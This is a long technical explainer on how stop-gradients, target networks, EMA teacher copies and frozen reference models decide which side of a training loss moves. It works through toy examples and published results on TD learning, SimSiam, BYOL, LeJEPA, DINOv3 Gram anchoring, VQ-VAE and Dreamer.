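# Stop-gradients, target networks and frozen references: deciding which side of a training loss moves

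## How a loss decides which quantity moves

Many methods for training neural networks compare two quantities that both depend on the network, such as its outputs for two crops of one photograph, or its estimate of a game position now and its estimate one move later. Training shrinks the difference between them by changing both, unless the programmer intervenes. Stop-gradients, target networks and frozen reference models each hold one side of the comparison fixed, for a single step or for a whole training run, so that only the other side moves.

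A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss is a formula that turns the network's outputs into one number, where lower is better. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. A gradient step subtracts from each weight its entry in that list multiplied by a small number, the step size. Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX compute the gradient by automatic differentiation. They record each operation on the way from weights to loss (the forward pass), then go back through the record and multiply derivatives together by the chain rule (the backward pass). The code for the loss therefore determines which of two quantities moves, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

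### Two numbers and the gap between them

Take the loss ½(a − b)², with a = 0 and b = 1, and let training adjust both numbers directly. The derivative with respect to a is a − b = −1, and with respect to b it is b − a = 1. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 therefore raises a to 0.1 and lowers b to 0.9. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap and leaves the sum a + b unchanged, so both numbers converge to 0.5.

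The stop-gradient operator, sg(·), changes this outcome without changing the value of the loss. It returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. In an example from JAX's reference documentation, the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, but with a stop-gradient around x it is 0. The forward value is 9 in both cases. If the loss is ½(a − sg(b))², b is the held side and stays at 1, while a is the moving side, covering a tenth of the remaining distance at each step and ending at 1.

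Stop-gradients can also cancel each other out. In the average of two mirrored terms, ½(a − sg(b))² and ½(b − sg(a))², each number is held fixed in one term and moves in the other, so the derivatives are exactly half their original size. a and b meet at 0.5 again, but more slowly. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, make this point about their own image-training method, which needs an extra piece of network on one side for its mirrored stop-gradients to affect the direction of training.

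### Detaching is not freezing

So far a and b have been separate numbers. In a real network they usually share weights, and then sg protects less than it appears to. Let one weight w supply both sides, with a = w and b = 2w. At w = 1 the gap is 1. With sg on b, the derivative of ½(w − sg(2w))² is w − 2w = −1, so a step of size 0.1 takes w to 1.1. That was the correct move for a target fixed at 2. But the target is 2w, which now equals 2.2, and the gap has grown to 1.1. (Further steps widen it without limit.)

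Without the stop-gradient, the loss is ½w², the step takes w down to 0.9, and the gap shrinks towards zero. If the programmer instead stores the number 2 in a separate variable that nothing updates, w climbs to 2 and stays there.

The example is an old one from reinforcement learning, where w and 2w estimate how much reward follows from two successive states. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) attributes the runaway growth to the target being more sensitive than the prediction to a change in the weight. In the paper's version no state ever yields a reward, so the right answer is w = 0. Training diverges if the target is detached, and reaches zero loss at a wrong answer if the target is frozen. Only the plain loss leads to w = 0. This ranking doesn't generalise, since in image representation learning the plain loss is the one that collapses.

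PyTorch has separate operations for freezing and detaching. Its documentation page *Autograd mechanics* describes freezing as a setting on the parameters themselves, `requires_grad_(False)`, after which they receive no gradient. The `detach()` command acts on a value in one place in one loss, and the weights that produce that value can still be trained through other routes, of which there are usually several. For example, *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), which presents a method for models that reason about images, detaches a set of numbers that divide one loss among the steps of the model's reasoning. This removes only one direct path, so the numbers, which are recomputed at every update, still change through the reward, a penalty term and the weights they share with the rest of the model.

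### Four ways to hold a side

Applying a stop-gradient (sg) to the live network is the weakest way to hold the target fixed, because the target is constant only within a training step and is recomputed at the next. The other three methods keep a second set of weights.

With a periodic refresh, the programmer copies the current weights into the second set every K steps and leaves the copy alone in between. An EMA copy follows the trained network continuously instead. If v stands for the copy's weights and w for the trained ones, each step applies

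v ← ρ·v + (1 − ρ)·w

where ρ is a number slightly below 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, gives 0.999 as a typical value. Unrolling the formula shows that the weights from j steps ago enter the copy with a share of (1 − ρ)ρʲ. Their average age is the sum of j(1 − ρ)ρʲ over all j, which comes to ρ/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.999 that is 999 steps, and for ρ = 0.99 it is 99. The half-life, by the formula in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024), is −log 2/log ρ, or about 693 steps at 0.999: half of the copy comes from weights more recent than that.

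The last option is a permanently frozen copy, which is the EMA formula with ρ = 1. Murphy notes that setting ρ = 0 gives the plain stop-gradient.

| Way of holding | Source of the held value | Age of its weights | What can still move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| sg on the live network | current weights | 0 steps | every update to shared weights |
| Periodic refresh | a copy taken every K steps | 0 to K − 1 steps, on average (K − 1)/2 | the next refresh |
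| EMA copy | a running average of past weights | on average ρ/(1 − ρ) steps | every update, scaled down by 1 − ρ |
| Permanent freeze | a copy taken once | grows for the whole run | only a change in its inputs |

A copy refreshed every 2,000 steps has about the same average age as an EMA copy with ρ = 0.999, but the two behave differently. The refreshed copy gives the trained network a fixed problem for 2,000 steps and then changes it abruptly, whereas the EMA copy changes it gradually at every step.

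The age formula assumes that training has run for many steps. Early on, an EMA copy that began at the network's initial weights still consists largely of them. At ρ = 0.999, they make up 37 per cent of the copy after 1,000 steps. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that this is a nuisance for image generators, whose initial weights are useless for the task. When training starts from a model that already behaves well, the programmer may want the copy to retain the initial weights.

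A second copy of the weights also takes up memory. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports 90 megabytes for a standard image network with 23.7 million weights. It describes this as manageable for most models but not for the largest general-purpose ones, which are also the models for which frozen references matter most.

### Updates that belong to no single loss

Much of this vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or situation. For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a response. A reward is a number that scores what happened, and a value is an estimate of the total reward still to come. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the value of one state towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next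 state. This is an example of bootstrapping, which means training a prediction towards a target that contains another prediction by the same model.

The JAX documentation page *Higher-order derivatives* works through one such update for an estimate with three weights. The earlier state has a value of −0.1, the later state 0.1, and the reward between them is 1, so the target is 1.1 and the error 1.2. With a stop-gradient on the target, the direction of the update is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Without it, the direction is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2). A step of size 0.1 in the first direction raises the prediction from −0.1 to 0.62 and, because the two states share weights, also raises the target from 1.1 to 1.58. The same step in the second direction raises the prediction to only 0.14 and lowers the target to 0.98. The reward is the only observed quantity in the target. TD learning uses the stop-gradient so that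 the reward updates the earlier state's value, whereas the full gradient would also lower the later state's value to bring the target closer to the old estimate for the earlier state.

Semi-gradient is the standard name for updates that count the effect of the weights on the estimate but ignore their effect on the target, and so include only part of the gradient (McGill University lecture slides, 2022).

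In a true gradient, the rate at which the first entry changes with the second weight must equal the rate at which the second entry changes with the first weight, because both are the same second derivative of the loss. Dropping part of the gradient with a stop-gradient can break that equality. In the JAX example the two rates are −1 and 2, so the TD update, according to JAX's page, "is not the gradient of any loss function".

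Updates that use stop-gradients may not follow the gradient of any function. For example, suppose a weight x is trained towards sg(x + y) and a weight y towards sg(y − x), each with half the squared error. The derivatives are −y and x, so with very small steps the point (x, y) circles the origin for ever, and the loss, ½(x² + y²), stays constant. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, liken this kind of terrain to an Escher drawing, in which one can keep walking without getting anywhere. Even when the updates do follow the gradient of some function, that function may not be the loss the code reports. In the detached one-weight example, the updates descend −½w² while the reported loss, ½w², rises.

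So the loss no longer reliably shows whether training is making progress. In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved for a broad class of image and video methods with a squared-distance loss that neither the stop-gradient update nor its EMA version is, in general, the gradient of any smooth function. They then trained video models for 300,000 steps with each method. The loss reached its lowest value early, but accuracy on recognising actions kept rising. Late in the run, accuracy declined with the stop-gradient and levelled off with the EMA copy. The weights never settled in either run. On this one task, with a simplified set-up, the loss curve was a poor guide to when to stop training.

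Updates with a stop-gradient can still be zero at the right answer even when they no longer minimize an objective. Shen and colleagues consider a squared loss in which the trained function appears only once outside the stop-gradient. They show that, under a mild condition on the form of the target, the updates are zero exactly where the function equals its own average target. In TD learning that point is the correct value function, at least if the network can represent it. They also show that the stop-gradient is necessary in MeanFlow, an objective for generating images in very few steps. The true solution is the only point where MeanFlow's updates are zero, and without the stop-gradient they would not be zero there.

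Whether training arrives there is a separate question. Asadi and colleagues write the loss as H(θ, w), where θ is the target's weights and w is the trained weights. For fixed θ this is ordinary regression, which gradient descent handles well. The difficulty comes from replacing θ with the new w, which plain TD does after every step and a target network does after every K steps. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, prove convergence for very wide two-layer networks when the pull towards the current target is stronger than the target's response to changes in the trained weights. They make the pull strong enough by adding noise and a penalty on large weights, which shift the final values away from the correct ones by an amount the proof bounds. I expect few real systems are checked for that condition.

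### Where the comparison takes place: on-policy data and KL divergence

Holding a target fixed sets what the network trains towards, while the training data determine at which states its predictions are compared with that target. Training is on-policy when the actions come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as stored actions from earlier versions of the agent. The one-weight example depends on off-policy training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that the example diverges when training updates only the first state, whereas an agent following the actual dynamics would also visit the second state and correct the estimate there.

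Methods that hold a policy near a reference model need a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same responses it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two agree, and it is not symmetric. With the trained policy as p and the reference as q, the average runs over the trained policy's own responses, and this is the reverse KL. The forward KL swaps the roles and averages over the reference's responses.

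Suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of one half each, and training pushes the policy to 0.99 and 0.01. The reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. As the policy's probability of the first response approaches 1, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL grows without bound. A reverse penalty therefore stays fairly small when the policy drops a response that the reference used to give, but it heavily penalizes responses that the reference would almost never give.

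For each case that follows, we ask what is held fixed, for how long, what else can still move it, and what error remains once the moving side has caught up. With a single weight and a detached target, the target is held at 2w for one step, updates to the shared weight can still move it, and the gap never closes. With the frozen target, the value 2 is held for the whole run, nothing can move it, and the remaining error is the full distance between 2 and the right answer.

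## Learning image representations without collapse: SimSiam and BYOL

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation, which simpler programs can use to classify the image or find objects in it. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without human labels. One common method is to make two altered views of a photograph by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring it, then train the encoder to give both views the same representation.

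An encoder trained to give two views of the same image matching representations can collapse, meaning that it outputs the same numbers for every image. The representations then match perfectly but are useless. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent collapse by also pushing the representations of different images apart, which works best with thousands of images at each step. BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which Grill and colleagues introduced in 2020, and SimSiam, which Chen and He published later that year, don't push representations apart. A constant output still minimizes their loss, but training doesn't normally reach it.

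SimSiam passes both views through the same encoder, a standard image network (ResNet-50) with three small layers on top, and gets the representations z1 and z2. A further two-layer network, the predictor h, then tries to guess one representation from the other. The loss is

½·D(h(z1), sg(z2)) + ½·D(h(z2), sg(z1))

where D is the negative cosine similarity, which is −1 when two vectors point the same way. Each view is the moving side in one term and the held side in the other. BYOL has the same structure, but its held side comes from an EMA copy of the encoder. According to Ponce and colleagues, the copy's ρ starts at 0.996, which corresponds to an average age of 249 steps, and rises to 1 during training.

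### What happens without the stop-gradient

Chen and He trained SimSiam for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then froze the encoder and trained a single linear layer on top of it to predict each photograph's category, a test called linear evaluation. Accuracy was 67.7 per cent. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, it was 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing.

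Without the stop-gradient, the loss fell at once to −1, its lowest possible value, and the spread of each output across images fell to zero. Together these show collapse, which the 0.1 per cent accuracy alone doesn't prove, because a run whose loss blows up would score the same. With the stop-gradient, the spread stayed near 1/√2048, or 0.022, as it would for vectors scattered evenly in all directions.

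The predictor matters as much as the stop-gradient, since accuracy was again 0.1 per cent without it. With a predictor left at its random initial weights, accuracy was 1.5 per cent, but the loss stayed high in that case, so training had failed to converge rather than collapsed. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs across a batch of images. Removing it from the small networks on top lowered accuracy to 34.6 per cent but did not cause collapse, although some researchers had initially suspected that it was what prevented collapse.

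Grill and colleagues at first thought that the EMA copy prevented collapse in BYOL, because accuracy without it was 0.3 per cent. They later reached 66.9 per cent without it by raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold. The copy still seems to help in long runs. In Chen and He's comparison, BYOL was less accurate than SimSiam after 100 epochs (66.5 against 68.1 per cent) but more accurate after 800 (74.3 against 71.3).

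### Collapse in a model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show what the stop-gradient removes. Let each view be a single number, x1 or x2. The encoder multiplies it by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The views share a signal whose average square is 1, and each adds its own independent noise with average square s, which stands for whatever the cropping and recolouring changed. So E[x1²] = E[x2²] = 1 + s and E[x1·x2] = 1, where E is the average over images and views. The loss is

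½E(p·w·x1 − w·x2)²

and w = 0 is the collapsed encoder.

Suppose training follows gradient flow, meaning gradient descent with very small steps. Since w appears in both the prediction and the target, its rate of change has two parts:

dw/dt = p·w·(1 − (1 + s)p) + w·(p − (1 + s))

The first part comes from the prediction and the second from the target. A stop-gradient on the target deletes the second part. The predictor appears only in the prediction, so its rate is the same either way:

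dp/dt = w²·(1 − (1 + s)p)

With the stop-gradient, w·dw/dt equals p·dp/dt, so w² − p² never changes. p moves towards 1/(1 + s), where dw/dt and dp/dt are both zero. If s = 0.25 and training starts from w = 1 and p = 0.5, then w² − p² stays at 0.75, p ends at 0.8, and w ends at √(0.75 + 0.64), or about 1.18.

The encoder weight w grows here because the prediction starts out too small. Raising w brings the prediction closer to the held target, but it also raises the target for the next step, as in the earlier example where w was trained towards 2w and grew without limit. This time w stops growing because p rises until the prediction is no longer too small. If p were fixed at 0.5, w would keep growing. The final p of 0.8 gives the best linear prediction of one noisy view from the other, so the remaining error comes only from the noise. The loss rises during this run, from 0.28 to 0.31.

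Without the stop-gradient, the two parts add up to −w·((1 + s)p² − 2p + 1 + s). For s = 0.25, the bracket is at least 0.45 for any p, so w decays to zero at least as fast as e^(−0.45t), and the loss also goes to zero.

| Stop-gradient on | Predictor | dw/dt for s = 0.25 | End of a run from w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the target | trained from p = 0.5 | p·w·(1 − 1.25p) | w = 1.18, p = 0.8 |
| the target | fixed at p = 1 | −0.25·w | w = 0 |
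| the predictor's input | trained from p = 0.5 | w·(p − 1.25) | w = 0 |
| nothing | trained from p = 0.5 | −w·(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25) | w = 0 |

Even the arrangement in the first row can fail from a bad starting point. If w starts at 0.5 and p at 1.2, w² − p² is −1.19, and w shrinks to zero by the time p has fallen to 1.09, before p can reach 0.8.

SimSiam's loss compares only the directions of vectors, so shrinking all of them would not change it. Collapse in a real network means that every image gets the same direction, which the toy model can't represent because it has only one output number. The toy model also has no depth or non-linear layers, and it can't lose some dimensions of a representation while keeping others.

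Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) close some of this gap in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, where the encoder and predictor are matrices. They show that the main directions of the predictor line up with those of the encoder's outputs if the data is evenly spread, the predictor is symmetric and the training dynamics meet a certain condition. Each direction then follows its own copy of the two-weight equations. They also prove that, without the stop-gradient, the encoder goes to zero, under an assumption that Ponce and colleagues later removed.

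The matrix version explains several findings that practitioners had reached by trial and error. If the predictor learns α times as fast as the encoder, the conserved quantity becomes w² − p²/α. With α = 10, the bad start above no longer collapses, and w settles at 0.41. This is consistent with the finding that a faster predictor prevented collapse in BYOL without its EMA copy. But a faster predictor also makes w grow less. In the run from w = 1 and p = 0.5, w would now end at 1.02 instead of 1.18, and with a predictor that is optimal at every step, w would not move at all. Tian and colleagues tried such a predictor on STL-10, a small image benchmark, and got at best 41 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 to 75 per cent for a predictor trained by gradient descent.

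Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. This gradually erases the influence of the starting point, because w² and p² converge. In the same STL-10 tests, it raised accuracy from about 71 to 74.5 per cent. But above a rate of 1/(4(1 + s)), which is 0.2 in the example, the weights can only settle at zero.

To test the theory, the paper computes the predictor from the statistics of its inputs instead of training it by gradient descent. After 300 epochs on ImageNet, this reached 72.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as BYOL's usual two-layer predictor (72.5) and better than a trained linear one (69.9). I find this the most convincing evidence that the linear model captures something real about the full-size networks.

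To estimate how often bad starts occur, Ponce and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a linear model with a single input number and weight decay, drawing the starting points and settings at random. The weights went to zero in 18 per cent of the runs with a stop-gradient and in 7.2 per cent of those with an EMA copy. These percentages depend on the sampling ranges and don't carry over to deep networks.

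### Competing explanations

Chen and He suggested instead that SimSiam implicitly solves a problem with two sets of unknowns, the encoder's weights and one stored target for each image. One can solve such a problem by alternating, as k-means clustering does, between improving the weights with the targets fixed and recomputing the targets. The stop-gradient is there because the targets are constants during the weight update. If this is right, the targets should also work when they are older than one step. Chen and He computed them in advance for 10 steps, 100 steps or a whole epoch. Training worked every time, and the 10-step and 100-step versions even did better than the original.

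On this account, the ideal target is an image's average representation over all possible alterations, and the predictor compensates for using only one of them at each step. Chen and He supported this by replacing the predictor with a running average of each image's past representations, which reached 55.0 per cent. They acknowledge that the hypothesis describes what SimSiam may be optimising but doesn't explain why it avoids collapse.

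Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, object that the running average is on the held side of the loss, whereas the predictor is on the moving side. They averaged the current network's outputs for 10 or 25 alterations of each image, without a predictor, and training collapsed. So averaging alone doesn't prevent collapse, and the running average may have helped because its contents were several epochs old. When they swapped the sides, holding the predictor's input and letting its target move, accuracy fell from 66.6 per cent to 1 per cent, which is chance level for 100 categories. The two-weight model also collapses under this swap.

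Their explanation splits each representation into a centre, which is the average over all images in the batch, and a residual, which is specific to the image. Collapse means the centre dominates. They find that SimSiam's update contains a push away from the centre, which they call de-centering, and a second effect that makes the dimensions of the representation less correlated. Keeping only the centre part of this extra update gave 48.1 per cent accuracy, and keeping only the residual part gave 66.2. Removing both caused collapse. A predictor that only adds one learned vector prevented collapse and reached 49.8 per cent, and the vector pointed almost exactly along the centre. The two-weight model has no centre, because its inputs average to zero, so it leaves out the kind of collapse that this explanation covers.

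Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, ask why collapse starts. They model the representations directly, without a network, in a classification task where the labels also have trainable representations. If every example can be matched to its label, nothing collapses. A small share of "frustrated" examples, which no consistent arrangement can fit, causes a slow collapse after a fast initial improvement. They saw the same pattern in real networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, where training accuracy rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling. A stop-gradient with a shared linear layer preserved the fast early improvement and kept the label representations apart. This result comes from a single run of 200 epochs, and they say rare collapses remain possible in longer runs.

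The noise s plays a similar role in the two-weight model. With s = 0 the two views are identical, and even the plain loss leaves w at 0.87 in the run from w = 1 and p = 0.5. When s > 0, the views disagree in a way no encoder can fit, and minimizing the plain loss removes this disagreement by shrinking everything.

SimSiam holds each view equally often, but if the held side matters this much, it may be worth choosing it more carefully. In *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, Lee and Lee (2023) pair up different images and find the two views, one from each image, whose representations are closest. Training moves each of these views towards the held view of its own image, which tends to pull the two images' representations apart. On ImageNet, this raised SimSiam's accuracy from 67.9 to 69.4 per cent and BYOL's from 69.9 to 71.1. They also report that training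 no longer collapses when they remove the predictor.

### Partial collapse in narrow networks

Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) show in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* that collapse can also be partial, to varying degrees. In a partial collapse, some dimensions of the representation become constant or repeat what others already contain. Chen and He's check on the spread of each output would miss the repeats, since every dimension can still vary.

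This happens when the network is too small for its data. SimSiam reached 68.1 per cent on ImageNet with ResNet-50, but only 30.0 with the smaller ResNet-18 and 16.8 with ResNet-34, which is deeper than ResNet-18. ResNet-18 did best when trained on 5 per cent of ImageNet, and more data made it worse. When it was trained on that much data or more, roughly the last 80 of its 512 independent directions of variation shrank to zero.

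Small here mostly means narrow. A 50-layer network with narrow layers and 31.9 million weights scored 17.5 per cent, while a 26-layer network with wide layers and half as many weights scored 61.7 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect that information can be lost at every narrow layer. The linear theory makes no prediction about this.

The loss alone does not reveal collapse. Across 22 trained models, the loss explained 6 per cent of the differences in accuracy, a measure of collapse explained 21 per cent, and the two together explained 95 per cent. A model can lower its loss by learning better features or by discarding the ones that are hard to predict, and only the collapse measure distinguishes the two.

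BYOL's EMA copy matters more in these small networks than the ResNet-50 results suggested. BYOL with ResNet-18 scored 47.6 per cent and showed no such collapse. Changing the order of the data also helped. Li and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained on one chunk at a time for the first part of the run, then on the whole dataset. This raised SimSiam with ResNet-18 to 48.3 per cent but did not improve ResNet-50, which had not collapsed.

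### LeJEPA: no held side at all

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, argue that stop-gradients and teacher copies are ad hoc tricks, and train without them. Their loss sends gradients through both views and adds a term, SIGReg, that penalizes collapse by pushing the representations of a batch towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. To limit computation, SIGReg projects the representations onto many random lines and tests whether the values along each line follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder maps every image to the same point, so it fails the test on every line. In the two-weight model, the equivalent would be a penalty that grows as the variance of w·x moves away from 1.

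The choice of a Gaussian comes from a proof about performance on later tasks. If a representation varies more in some directions than in others, a regularised linear classifier will do worse on at least one task than it would with equal variance in every direction. Equal variance is therefore the safest choice when the later tasks are unknown.

LeJEPA has one setting to tune, the balance between its two loss terms. A large vision transformer (ViT-H/14) trained with it reached 79 per cent in linear evaluation on ImageNet. LeJEPA's training loss also tracks accuracy closely, which would be useful in practice, since SimSiam's loss is a poor guide to accuracy.

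A year later, Das and Chaudhari (2026) reported in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the features don't reach the Gaussian target. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but matching the two views ties length and direction together, so the two terms of the loss conflict. Their replacement, PolarReg, constrains lengths and directions separately without requiring them to be independent. On ImageNet it matches LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs. This weakens the case for the Gaussian target but strengthens the case that an explicit penalty can replace a held side.

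### Gram anchoring: holding similarities to an earlier teacher

The largest self-supervised image models still use teacher networks, but they have a different problem. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 7 billion weights towards an EMA teacher. This type of network cuts the image into small square patches and outputs a vector for each patch, plus one for the whole image. Classification kept improving over a million training steps, but segmentation, the task of outlining objects, got worse after about 200,000. Segmentation relies on the patch vectors, and by 600,000 steps many of these had become similar to the vectors of unrelated parts of the image.

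An EMA teacher can't prevent this, because it follows the student and picks up the same drift. The remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a second teacher, a saved copy of the EMA teacher from an early stage of training. The new loss compares the similarities between patches:

‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the student's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds the same for the saved teacher. Multiplying either matrix by its own transpose gives its Gram matrix, a table of the similarity between every pair of patches. The vectors can change without changing this table, for instance if they all rotate together. The student can therefore keep learning new features as long as patches that had similar vectors before still do.

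Siméoni and colleagues switched this loss on only after a million steps, and it repaired the patch vectors within the next 10,000. The score on the ADE20k segmentation benchmark rose from 50.3 to 53.6 with a teacher from step 200,000, and to 55.7 when that teacher was also given the images at double resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2 to 88.0 per cent.

Teachers from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked equally well as anchors, but one from step 1,000,000 was harmful because its own patch similarities had already degraded. The main recipe still replaces the anchor with the current EMA teacher every 10,000 steps, and segmentation improved further after these replacements. This is presumably safe because the early anchor has by then repaired the network that supplies the next one. When the same team trained smaller models to match the frozen, finished 7-billion-weight model, patch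 similarities did not degrade, and they left Gram anchoring out. This fits the idea that a moving teacher contributes to the degradation, although the students were also much smaller.

Others have since adopted the method with a permanently frozen anchor. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, uses its own teacher from step 200,000 as the anchor for a final 20,000 steps. The method's results seem to depend on the model and the anchor. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the standard version with one that starts from a checkpoint of DINO, an earlier model in the same family. In a mid-sized transformer, the DINO version made it much easier to match the same spot across two views of a scene. In a larger one, it didn't consistently improve matching, but the deeper layers kept more information about each patch's appearance.

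## Splitting one loss into two directions: VQ-VAE and Dreamer

In SimSiam's loss, each view moves in one term and stays fixed in the other, and the two terms have equal weight. If the weights are unequal, both sides still move, but one moves faster. Two well-known methods use unequal weights. The vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) compresses images or sound into a grid or string of symbols, and the Dreamer agents learn to act by practising inside a learned model of their surroundings.

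### A code and an encoder output

An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the encoder's output. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, which replaces the encoder's output z with the nearest vector e, or code, from a learned table called the codebook before passing it to the decoder. Storing an image then takes only the row numbers of its codes. With 512 codes in the codebook and a 32-by-32 grid of codes for each 128-by-128-pixel photograph, this took about 43 times fewer bits than storing the pixels.

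Looking up the nearest code has no useful derivative, because a tiny change in z usually leaves the choice of code unchanged. Training therefore copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output. In code, the decoder's input becomes z + sg(e − z), which equals e in the forward pass and has a derivative of 1 with respect to z. This trick, the straight-through estimator, means that the codebook receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss. Two more terms bring z and e together:

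‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

The first term, the codebook loss, moves the code towards the encoder output. The second, the commitment loss, moves the encoder output towards the code. Both measure the same distance, but the commitment loss is weighted by β, which van den Oord and colleagues set to 0.25.

In one dimension, with encoder output z = 1, code e = 0, β = 0.25 and no reconstruction loss, the derivative is −2 for e and 0.5 for z. A step of size 0.1 therefore moves e to 0.2 and z to 0.95. The code moves four times as far as the encoder output at every step, so z + 0.25e stays at 1 and the two meet at 0.8, where the encoder output has covered a fifth of the original gap. For other values of β, they meet at 1/(1 + β).

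In a full model, many encoder outputs share each code. The code moves towards their average, but the reconstruction loss keeps the outputs apart, so some distance always remains between them and the code. The four-to-one ratio also assumes plain gradient descent. Van den Oord and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. This largely cancels any constant factor on the codebook loss. β still affects the encoder, where the commitment loss competes with the reconstruction loss.

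The VQ-VAE results did not vary for β between 0.1 and 2.0. In the one-dimensional example, the encoder output and the code meet at 0.91 when β is 0.1 and at 0.33 when β is 2.0, where the encoder output moves twice as fast as the code. Within this range, moving both sides seems to matter much more than the exact ratio of their speeds.

### Removing the pull on the encoder

Van den Oord and colleagues added the commitment loss because encoder outputs can grow without limit if the codes learn more slowly than the encoder. Suppose the encoder output z and the code e both start at 0, and the decoder works best with an input of 2, giving a reconstruction loss of ½(e − 2)². The straight-through gradient keeps raising z while e is below 2, however large z already is. If e follows slowly, at a rate of 0.01·(z − e), z reaches 20 before e reaches 2. With a commitment loss at β = 0.25, z peaks at 3.8.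 *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) warns that training speech models without this loss can diverge, with outputs of unbounded size.

Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, removed the commitment loss from VQGAN, a VQ-VAE whose reconstruction loss also measures visual similarity. They trained each version for 100,000 steps on 20,000 photographs. Removing the loss cut the share of codes in use from 82.7 to 3.7 per cent with 1,024 codes, and from 8.0 to 0.3 per cent with 16,384. The reconstructions also got much worse, as the first two columns of results below show. The scores are rFID, a distance between the statistics of the original and reconstructed images (lower is better).

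| Codes | β = 0.25 | β = 0 | β = 0.25, codes replaced | β = 0, codes replaced | β = 0.25, codes replaced, 30,000-step warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 87.8 | 161.4 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 61.8 |
| 16,384 | 81.0 | 300.1 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 49.8 |
| 65,536 | 83.6 | 368.2 | 67.9 | 54.5 | 46.7 |

The benefit of the commitment loss is less clear in the next two columns. In these runs, the codebook started from clusters of encoder outputs, and training replaced unused codes with fresh encoder outputs. Without the commitment loss, reconstructions were slightly worse with 1,024 codes but better with the larger codebooks.

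Zhao and colleagues trace the cost of the commitment loss to directions in which the encoder's outputs vary only a little. In a linear version of the model, each direction has an encoder weight u and a decoder weight v. If the codebook is too coarse to represent a direction, the decoder receives zero for it, so v stops changing and u follows

du/dt = 2σ²(v − βu)

where σ² is the variance of the data in that direction. The v comes from the reconstruction loss and the −βu from the commitment loss. With β = 1 and equal weights, the two cancel and the direction never develops. With β = 0, u keeps growing until the codebook can represent the direction. Real models lose directions too. With 16,384 codes and replacement, just three directions accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the codebook.

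The last column shows results for the remedy, which is to train the encoder and decoder without a codebook for the first 30,000 of the 100,000 steps. The codebook then varied in 15 directions instead of three, and the reconstructions were better than those from β = 0 at every codebook size. So the pull towards the codebook does most of its harm early in training, while the encoder still has much to learn.

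### Training a prediction towards an observation

Dreamer's world model is a network that predicts the consequences of actions. The agent improves its policy on imagined sequences, which the world model generates and which are 15 steps long in DreamerV2. At each step of training on real experience, the world model computes two probability distributions over the current state, which consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The inferred state q, or posterior, uses the current image and the history. The predicted state p, or prior, uses only the history, including the latest action. Imagined sequences contain no images, so they depend entirely on the predicted state.

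The training loss includes KL(q‖p), which can fall in two ways. The prediction can become more accurate, or the inferred state can become vaguer until it matches a poor prediction. Early in training the predictions are poor, so moving the inferred state towards them discards information that the encoder has just extracted from the image. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, therefore wrote the KL twice:

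0.8·KL(sg(q)‖p) + 0.2·KL(q‖sg(p))

The first term trains the prediction towards the inferred state, and the second does the reverse. Their sum has the same value as KL(q‖p), so this "KL balancing" changes only the gradients. A further coefficient multiplies the whole expression. It is 0.1 for Atari games and 1.0 for continuous control tasks such as simulated robots, so the effective weights for Atari are 0.08 and 0.02.

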